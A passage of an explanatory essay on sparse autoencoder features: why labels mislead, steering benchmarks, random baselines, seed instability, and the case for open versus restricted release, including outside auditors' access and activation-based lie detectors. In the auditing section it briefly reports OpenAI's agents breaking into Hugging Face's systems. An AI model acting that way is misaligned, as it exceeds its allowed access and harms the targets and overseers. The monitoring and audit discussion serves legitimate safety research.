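A feature can be a poor detector partly because of feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model's activation has two numbers, the first for "starts with L" and the second for "lion". The word "lamp" gives (1, 0) and "lion" gives (1, 1).

An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs both words perfectly, but it needs both features for "lion", so the penalty is 2λ. Suppose a second SAE instead has (1, 1) as the lion feature's direction, which already includes the L. It can then compute the L feature's strength as the first number minus the second, which is 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion". The reconstruction is still perfect, but only one feature is active on each word. The penalty for "lion" falls to λ, so training favours the second SAE.

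The page for the L feature would show "lamp", "letter" and "lemon" but not "lion", and its label would probably be "words starting with L". A visitor who used the feature to count L-words would undercount them, and one who used a feature to detect harmful requests could miss an entire class of them. To find such gaps, the visitor has to type in the missing cases.

### AxBench and the reply to it

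Steering is a more direct test of whether a feature affects the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods by testing how well each could work a given concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. The methods included prompting, which tells the model to mention the concept, and LoRA, a form of extra training that uses little compute and adds small adjustments to the model's weights.

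A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean:

rating = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

If any part is 0, the overall rating is 0. When a feature for alcohol was strengthened, Gemma 2 9B answered a question about how to say "good evening" in French with "Bonsoir" and a warning to drink responsibly. The answer scored 1 for fluency and 2 for both concept and instruction, for an overall rating of 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. When a feature for China was strengthened, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer scored 2 for concept but 0 for instruction, so its overall rating was 0.

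Sparse autoencoders did badly in tests by Wu and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". They found prompting much more effective than the other approaches.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench, which relied on labels from Neuronpedia, gave SAEs the wrong features and labels. They instead took posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used the same strength for all of them.

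SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's published result for LoRA when it used features and labels from several of the forums. 100 randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as in the original benchmark. The new labels were only part of the improvement, since the features that the new method selected also steered better than random ones when they kept their old Neuronpedia labels.

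The reply shows that some SAE features steer well and that Neuronpedia's labels are a poor guide to finding them. It is weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from the original benchmark, which used different labels. Prompting also did better with the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have too. Prompting remained ahead of SAEs, and Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful for checking what a feature does.

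The ratings are imperfect too. When steered with a feature for cavalry, the model explained that "the horse is ready to eat" means the animal is hungry, and the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept. A feature for Spain made the model write a comment in Spanish in some code, which also got 0. Both answers seem related to the label, so a visitor who steers with a feature should read the outputs as well as their ratings.

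### Random baselines

High benchmark scores for SAEs mean little if the benchmark also gives high scores to something that has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights were random numbers. The explanations of the resulting features scored about as well as those for a trained model. This is probably because even a random model gives each word its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday" that reflects the text rather than anything the model learned.

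According to a comment on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought they were partly due to how the explanations were written and scored. A later version of the paper is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which places the problem more in the metrics than in the SAEs. That version limits the finding to "many settings" and concludes that a high average score is not enough by itself.

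Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used real models and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline, the features' directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder is trained. In another, the encoder's weights stay random while its thresholds and the features' directions are trained. In a third, the directions are trained but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

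The third baseline nearly matched fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Its explanations scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs. Its single best features sorted texts with 0.69 accuracy, compared with 0.72, and it scored slightly higher on RAVEL, at 0.73 compared with 0.72.

But this baseline is less random than it sounds, because the SAE still has plenty of room to learn. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 is high for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, because two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

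The stricter baselines did worse than trained SAEs on some tests. In one comparison, a trained SAE reproduced 85% of the variation in the activations, compared with 58% for the version with fixed directions and 60% for the one with a fixed encoder. On RAVEL, fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, while trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. But among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, and on sparse probing, fixed random directions and trained ones both scored 0.70 with an average of 225 active features.

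By comparison, explanations for Paulo and colleagues' untrained SAE, which had random weights, scored 0.54 on detection. So training matters for interpretability scores, but a partly random SAE can score almost as well as a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of SAEs.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, found 43%. In an easier version where all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9%, while the others still found almost none.

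Artificial data leaves out much of what happens in a language model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) add features that occur together or belong to larger categories, and also find that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features. They treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails on data built from separate directions is unlikely to work on a real model. So if someone browsing a platform can't find a feature for a concept, that is very weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, particularly if the concept is rare.

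### Training the same SAE again

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. For an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. A new training run would have replaced the other 92,000 or so with different features, which suggests that SAEs don't find a fixed list of the model's own concepts.

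The share depends on the SAE's design. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than the newer TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. But TopK did best in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, so no design is clearly the most trustworthy. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be taken as a complete or universal list of what the model uses.

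In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a similar version of each SAE feature would appear in another SAE trained independently. The stable features, those likely to reappear, accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and were mostly rare features that responded to particular spellings or forms of words.

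Unstable features may still reflect real structure in a model. Suppose activations are spread evenly in all directions on a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with features at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another with features at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Both describe the plane equally well, but the closest features in the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, so a strict comparison would count them as different. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in an artificial model, where SAEs recovered the same group of directions each time but divided it up differently. An unstable feature may therefore be evidence that the model represents something in that region, but a poor basis for a theory on its own.

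### Checking a feature page

The "buffer" feature from Gemma 2 9B is good for practice because Paulo and colleagues released explanations for its SAE with Neuronpedia and described how they made them.

A visitor should first record exactly which feature the page describes. Here it is feature 209 of the layer 8 Gemma Scope SAE that has 131,000 features, with an average of 41 active per token. "The buffer feature of Gemma" would not identify it, because the same layer has other SAEs with other features. The visitor should also note whether the live test runs the original model or the chat-tuned version, since a feature may behave differently in the two.

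The next check is where the explanation came from. Llama 3.1 70B wrote it from 40 examples of 32 tokens each, which the team had drawn from 10 million tokens of web text. Examples from a different text collection might have led to a different label. For the Gemma SAEs with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of the features in a layer were never active in this web text, compared with only 1% in the Pile. A score from one draw deserves little weight, and van der Ben and colleagues also ask researchers to report how many times they drew examples and how stable the scores were.

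If the page shows only the top examples, they will probably all be about buffers. The weaker examples include "buff" and "Buffy", so the feature may respond to the letters "buff" as well as, or instead of, the idea of a buffer. Sentences that contain one without the other can test this.

| Test sentence | If it responds to the idea of a buffer | If it responds to the letters "buff" |
|---|---|---|
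| The marsh acts as a buffer against floods. | active | active |
| A strip of parkland keeps the factory away from the houses. | active | inactive |
| He buffed the car until it shone. | inactive | active |
| We watched Buffy all weekend. | inactive | active |

The fuller explanation mentions zones and cushions, so the feature may be strongly active on "buffer" and only faintly on "Buffy".

A simple baseline for this feature is a text search for "buff". The fuller explanation sorted 93% of the test texts correctly. If the search does as well on the same texts, the feature may be detecting little more than a spelling, and a study of how models represent protection or separation should use a different feature. For steering, the baseline is a prompt that asks the model to mention buffers.

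The last test on the page is to strengthen the feature by several amounts and compare the results with those from a random direction of the same size. Answers that turn to barriers and safety margins would be evidence that the feature represents the idea of a buffer, while a run of words such as "buffet" and "buffalo" would be evidence that it represents the letters those words share. A lack of change wouldn't by itself refute either explanation.

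None of this shows whether another SAE would contain the feature. Most visitors can't retrain an SAE, but they can run the same sentences through the SAE with 16,000 features at the same layer. The two SAEs differ in size as well as in training run, so failing to find a matching feature proves little. If a feature in the second SAE is active on the same sentences as the original feature and inactive on the others, the visitor has some reason to think the pattern belongs to Gemma and not just to one SAE.

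## The case for open release and the case for restriction

Nearly all the tests that found bad labels, unstable scores and features that change with the random seed relied on downloadable models and SAEs. Outsiders could not have run them on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet. This is a strong practical reason to release interpretability artefacts, but developers also have reasons to withhold them. How good those reasons are depends on the artefact and on who already has access to the model.

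### Arguments for openness

Interpretability results are easy to get wrong, so other people need to be able to repeat them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. The field has no standard way to audit experiments, and Lan and colleagues think this is why its findings are little used in medical AI and autonomous systems. Shared files don't settle such a dispute by themselves, but a team that wants to know why two results differ needs to start from the same model, SAE and settings.

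Openness also lets outsiders check developers' safety claims. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), releasing a model's weights makes it easier for researchers to find its flaws. Developers accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a protection against blind spots. Suppose a company reports that a feature for deception stayed inactive in all its tests. Readers would need to know how often that feature misses deception, and the company has little incentive to publish a high miss rate.

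Lin argues that people outside the large laboratories should have access to interpretability tools, and in announcing the open-source Neuronpedia he promises them "for absolutely everyone, for free". He reasons that if faster research raised the chance of a good outcome from advanced AI by even 0.01%, the expected number of lives saved would be very large. However, nobody can measure that 0.01%, and someone worried about misuse could use the same calculation to argue for restriction.

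The compute saved by reuse is easier to measure. Google used over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute on the first Gemma Scope. If ten groups had each made an equivalent set, they would have used more than twice GPT-3's training compute, and most groups couldn't have afforded to start. McDougall and colleagues say the first set made possible research on why models present false claims as fact, how to identify secrets stored in a model, and how to train safer models.

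### Arguments for restriction

Goodfire filtered its features and Alibaba's Qwen team attached terms of use because both worried about misuse. Anthropic left out details of Claude 3 Sonnet partly because the model was proprietary. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that outside evaluators' findings could reveal trade secrets.

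Interpretability has also become commercially valuable, and a company that can sell its analysis of a model has an obvious reason not to give it away. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire in 2026. According to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's valuation that February, but Goodfire's managers expected to earn more by staying independent and selling to several developers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, which creates another market.

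Some safety researchers also fear that interpretability will speed up the development of more capable AI. They worry mainly about published ideas, whereas misuse and leaks can also come from released files.

### What an artefact adds to the risk of misuse

The decision to release a particular SAE should depend on its marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what already exists. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a broad consensus that people should judge the openness of AI models this way. People have used work on model internals to weaken the safeguards of open-weight models, but that alone doesn't show that an SAE should stay private, because many of the people who might misuse it can do harm without it.

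Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists its six steps:

1. Specify who might do what harm, and how.
2. Estimate the risk without the release.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Gather evidence of the added risk.
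5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues designed the steps for model weights and found too little research to estimate the marginal risk of releasing weights. Two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still criticizes most evaluations for not systematically comparing a model with existing alternatives. The same steps at least show which comparison to make for SAEs.

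| Artefact | What it adds for someone with the model's weights | What it adds for someone with only a chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| SAE weights | saves the cost of training an SAE | almost nothing, because the SAE needs activations |
| Explanations and example texts | save time looking for relevant features | an incomplete list of topics that the model distinguishes |
| Steering on a website | saves hardware and setup time | a new ability to change the model, within the host's limits |

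Someone with the weights can already alter the model, so an SAE adds risk only by reducing the time, money or skill needed to do so. That reduction may matter to a person with little expertise, but the evidence on steering suggests that it is usually small. Prompting worked better than SAEs for adding concepts to a model's answers, and Goodfire found it hard to suppress behaviours. But those experiments mostly concerned ordinary topics, so they are only weak evidence about safeguards.

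Released files alone add little to what someone with only a chat interface can do. But a website that offers steering on a closed model gives visitors an ability that the developer had reserved for itself. Although the host can restrict which features visitors use, it has to consider misuse before opening the site.

This comparison can change if somebody steals the weights of a closed model. An SAE that had been useless to outsiders would then become useful to the thief, and the developer couldn't take back the copies of the SAE it had already released.

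### What published features reveal about a closed model

Publishing an SAE's weights unavoidably reveals the model's width, but the width is only a rough guide to the model's size. A standard language model has roughly 12 × width² parameters per layer, or about 0.8 billion at a width of 8,192. Llama 3.1 70B has this width and 80 layers, so the rule gives 64 billion, which is fairly close. An outsider who knew only the width would have to guess the number of layers, and guesses from 40 to 120 would give 32 to 97 billion parameters. The rule also fails for models that use only some of their parameters on each token.

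Example texts can also reveal information a developer wants to keep private. If the developer takes them from private training data, every feature page publishes some of that data. Using a public collection avoids this, but the page may still show how the model splits words into tokens. Anthropic hid this for Claude 3 Sonnet by using a simplified tokenizer.

Researchers have demonstrated other leaks from model outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites work that recovered architectural details from log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that ordinary API access has been enough to extract training text and to train imitations of leading models.

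Log-probabilities can leak a model's width, the number of values in each activation, and feature pages could do the same. Before conversion to probabilities, a token's score is its output row multiplied by the final activation. If activations have only two values, every complete list of scores is a mixture of the same two lists, however large the vocabulary. An outsider who collects enough lists can find the width by counting how many are independent. The scores of promoted tokens on a feature page come from the same kind of multiplication, so complete lists for enough features would also leak the width. A page that shows ten tokens at each end gives far less to work with. Charnock and colleagues discuss the leak only for log-probabilities, and its extension to features is an inference from the formula.

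Larger leaks from published features remain conjecture. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with access to activations and gradients (which measure how the output changes when an internal number changes) might recover some or even all of a model's parameters. But a feature page gives no gradients and only a few feature strengths per token. It is also unclear how much features reveal about training data. A feature for Portuguese tax law might suggest that the developer trained its model on Portuguese legal documents, but whether the feature appears also depends on the text used to train the SAE. A list of features might also hint at how a model's safeguards work, but a visitor could learn much of this by asking the model questions.

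A developer that fears leaks therefore has good reason to check where its example texts come from and to keep complete score lists private. It can do both and still release some features.

### The debate on publishing interpretability research

Understanding a system usually makes it easier to improve, so research meant to make AI safer could also make it more capable. Marius and Lawrence asked several safety researchers about this for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They write that most advances in AI came from general insights and trial and error, and that interpretability had contributed to very few. They don't find this entirely reassuring, because interpretability may just have been too weak to be useful for anything. They expect better tools to help both safety and capabilities.

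One proposal is "differential publishing", in which researchers first show work that might speed up capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish everything else widely. Its proponents also warn that a few publications will probably have most of the effect, so a series of harmless papers doesn't show that the next one will be harmless.

The researchers who were asked disagreed about publishing interpretability research. Richard, who gave only his first name, thought it clearly good to publish almost all of it. Neel Nanda, who built Neuroscope, thought the choice of research mattered more than the choice of what to publish, and that newcomers worried far too much. Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques make models easier to understand but worse at their tasks. He added that it may often be best not to do work that is too risky to publish.

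Lucius was more worried. He thought solving alignment might require understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who understood that much could probably build much better models. He wanted researchers to agree on how to share sensitive results before they produced any. Nate Soares's ideal was a large community that shares its work internally, keeps it from the rest of the world and promises not to use it to advance capabilities.

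Others argued against secrecy. One commenter quoted the writer 1a3orn, who compared interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which improved because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then easily look inside their models. Another commenter, who works at a university, argued that academics will publish something anyway, so it is better to interest them in interpretability than to leave them to work on capabilities. James Payor replied that people overestimate the benefits of publishing, and suggested sharing results with trusted groups. When another commenter asked how this would work outside a single organisation, Payor had no good answer, especially for independent researchers.

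There are few cases to judge by. *Interpretability externalities case study* examines H3, a design for language models that some people saw as a capability advance that came from interpretability. One person replied that H3 shouldn't change anyone's opinion much in either direction. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a broader example, crediting long study of attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, with many fundamental improvements to models. It also says these analyses may have been informal and partly intuitive, so they provide little evidence about the effects of publishing a set of features.

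The SAEs on platforms like Neuronpedia fit only the models they were trained on, whereas an insight into how language models work can help anyone design the next one. In a footnote to their LessWrong post, Marius and Lawrence write that a "sparse coding scheme", the family of methods that includes SAEs, is less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into how models store features. Results since then mostly support this. SAE features were no better than other methods at choosing training examples, and Alibaba's team used them to fix a fault that affected fewer than one answer in a hundred. The fear of speeding up capability research is therefore a better reason to delay some papers than to close a feature database.

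Anthropic has mostly published its methods and withheld the features it found in Claude. That makes sense if a company mainly wants to protect a particular model, but not if it mainly wants to slow capability research.

### Between open and closed

A developer doesn't have to choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing. The four common compromises prevent different things.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | Cost to honest users | Can the developer reverse it? |
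|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features | leaks from everything left out | they can't tell whether the selection is typical | it can add features but can't recall copies |
| Filtered features | easy searches for dangerous topics | they can't tell a removed feature from one that never existed | it can restore removed features but can't recall published ones |
| Vetted researchers | use by strangers | applications, delays, secrecy agreements, and results that few others can repeat | it can end access but can't erase what people learned |
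| Hosted access without weights | copying the SAE, and experiments the host doesn't allow | limits on use, and a host that can read their inputs | yes, at any time |

Publishing only selected features gives the least protection relative to the information it withholds, because a developer can reduce leaks in other ways and still show a fair sample. If the developer published 1,000 features chosen at random, readers could estimate the share of features with no clear pattern to within about 3 percentage points. Someone outside the company should pick the random numbers, so that readers don't have to trust the developer that the sample is random.

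Filters have to identify the dangerous features, usually from their explanations. Suppose 1,000 features out of a million concern dangerous topics, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 900 dangerous features and 9,990 harmless ones, and misses 100 dangerous ones. Researchers who study fraud or refusals lose many of the features they need. Filtering is even less useful if the developer releases the unfiltered SAE weights or the model, because anyone can then look for the missing features. It works best on a website that hosts a closed model.

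Hosted access is the easiest form of release to reverse, which helps a developer that discovers a problem. But it also leaves users dependent on the developer's plans, which can change, as Goodfire's did.

A developer that isn't sure how much to release can start with an arrangement it can reverse, then widen access as it learns more. This is fair to outsiders only if the developer also says when it will review the decision and what evidence would change it. Otherwise the initial restrictions can easily become permanent.

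### Access for auditors

Most recent proposals for outside access to closed models concern auditors who test for danger or dishonesty. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers. At the middle level, the evaluator also has limited access to internals, such as log-probabilities and activations, and can train the model further on their own data. At the highest, the evaluator can read and change all activations and use gradients. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for models with a large jump in capabilities, or when the decision to release depends on the evaluation's result.

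Some researchers think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably manage the risk of leaks. An evaluator can study activations through an API while the parameters stay on the developer's servers, or work on-site with an account that expires. Evaluators also have limited time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internals as highly limited and at each developer's discretion.

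More access isn't always useful. Goyal and colleagues trained small detectors to tell whether four open-weight language models were lying, and varied how many internal layers the detectors received as input. They scored each detector by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Labelled conversations | No internal layers | One internal layer |
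|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The layer closest to the output gave nearly all the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average. A developer could therefore give lie-detection auditors most of what they need without exposing the whole model. But even with the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the detectors hadn't seen in training. For one kind, additional layers made the result worse. The study used raw activations, so it doesn't show whether SAE features would work as well.

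An auditor who uses an interface hosted by the developer has to trust that it answers the question the auditor asked. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated developers of small classifiers who secretly returned the answer to a different question. Detectors given only the yes-or-no answer did no better than chance. Their scores rose by 0.08 on average with the classifier's raw output score, by another 0.06 with the last internal layer and by another 0.05 with the first. Internal access can therefore help auditors check the host as well as the model, although classifiers with five inputs are much simpler than language models.

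Auditors who get such access often give up some independence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the balance of power between evaluators and companies lopsided.

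OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators the kind of access an employee has. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive training data, source code and checkpoints, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire's researchers will analyze the internals of models during training. Their findings go mainly to OpenAI's staff, but Goodfire plans to publish some.

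The terms are stricter than Altman's promise suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property and can choose which employees Apollo talks to. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project lasting only six weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but says the access is "nothing like employee level". He also quotes a useful protection from Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

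OpenAI and Anthropic both dispute that they want to control the results. OpenAI told Reuters that it doesn't seek approval rights over the full text of reports, and Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. Anthropic does reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. Even when evaluators decide what to publish, very few people can check their reports. Vetted access is a good way to investigate a closed model, but it can't replace the many independent tests that open SAEs make possible.

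### A laboratory with two SAEs

Suppose a laboratory has two SAEs, each with a million features. One is for a closed commercial model, and the other is for an open-weight model that the laboratory released a year ago. It has collected example texts for both SAEs from a public dataset and used a language model to write explanations of the features.

For the open-weight model, the laboratory starts with a specific harm, such as a fraudster using the model to write scam messages. The fraudster already has the weights, and an SAE doesn't change how spam filters and banks' security checks work. To measure what the SAE adds, the laboratory gives two groups of testers the same task in a closed environment, one with only the model and the other with the SAE as well. Suppose the first group takes 30 hours on average and the second takes 27. With a handful of people in each group, the difference may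 be chance, and even a real three-hour difference is a weak reason to withhold the SAE from everyone. If only the group with the SAE succeeded, the laboratory should delay the release and find out why.

The result covers one kind of harm and a few testers, and the laboratory can't take the files back after release. It therefore repeats the test for the worst misuse it can think of. If the differences stay small, it releases the weights, example texts, explanations and training code. It doesn't filter the features, because that would inconvenience honest researchers more than someone who can train another SAE.

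The closed model's SAE weights would be almost useless to both fraudsters and honest researchers. But releasing them would reveal the model's width, and they would become more dangerous if someone stole the model. The laboratory therefore loses little by keeping them private. Outsiders instead need a way to run the model and see its features.

| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE weights | public | private |
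| Example texts and explanations | public for all features | public for 1,000 features that an outsider picks at random |
| Feature strengths on new text | anyone can compute them | hosted, for researchers who apply |
| Steering | anyone can do it | hosted, for vetted researchers only |
| Raw activations | anyone can compute them | auditors only, starting with one layer |

The laboratory publishes the rules for applications and lets researchers report unfavourable results without its approval. It may ask them to leave out details such as the model's width, but they can say they left something out. It also pays for the server for at least two years so other approved researchers can repeat the experiments.

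Under this plan, the public still cannot check most claims about the closed model. The open-weight SAE only helps them check the method. If the two models have similar designs and the laboratory trained both SAEs the same way, a fault in the public SAE is a reason to look for the same fault in the private one. After a year, the laboratory reviews what researchers found, whether anyone misused the access and whether the model's width is still worth hiding. If it has released the closed model's weights by then, most reasons for keeping that model's SAE private disappear. It should still repeat the misuse test before releasing the SAE, because people with the weights could now use it.
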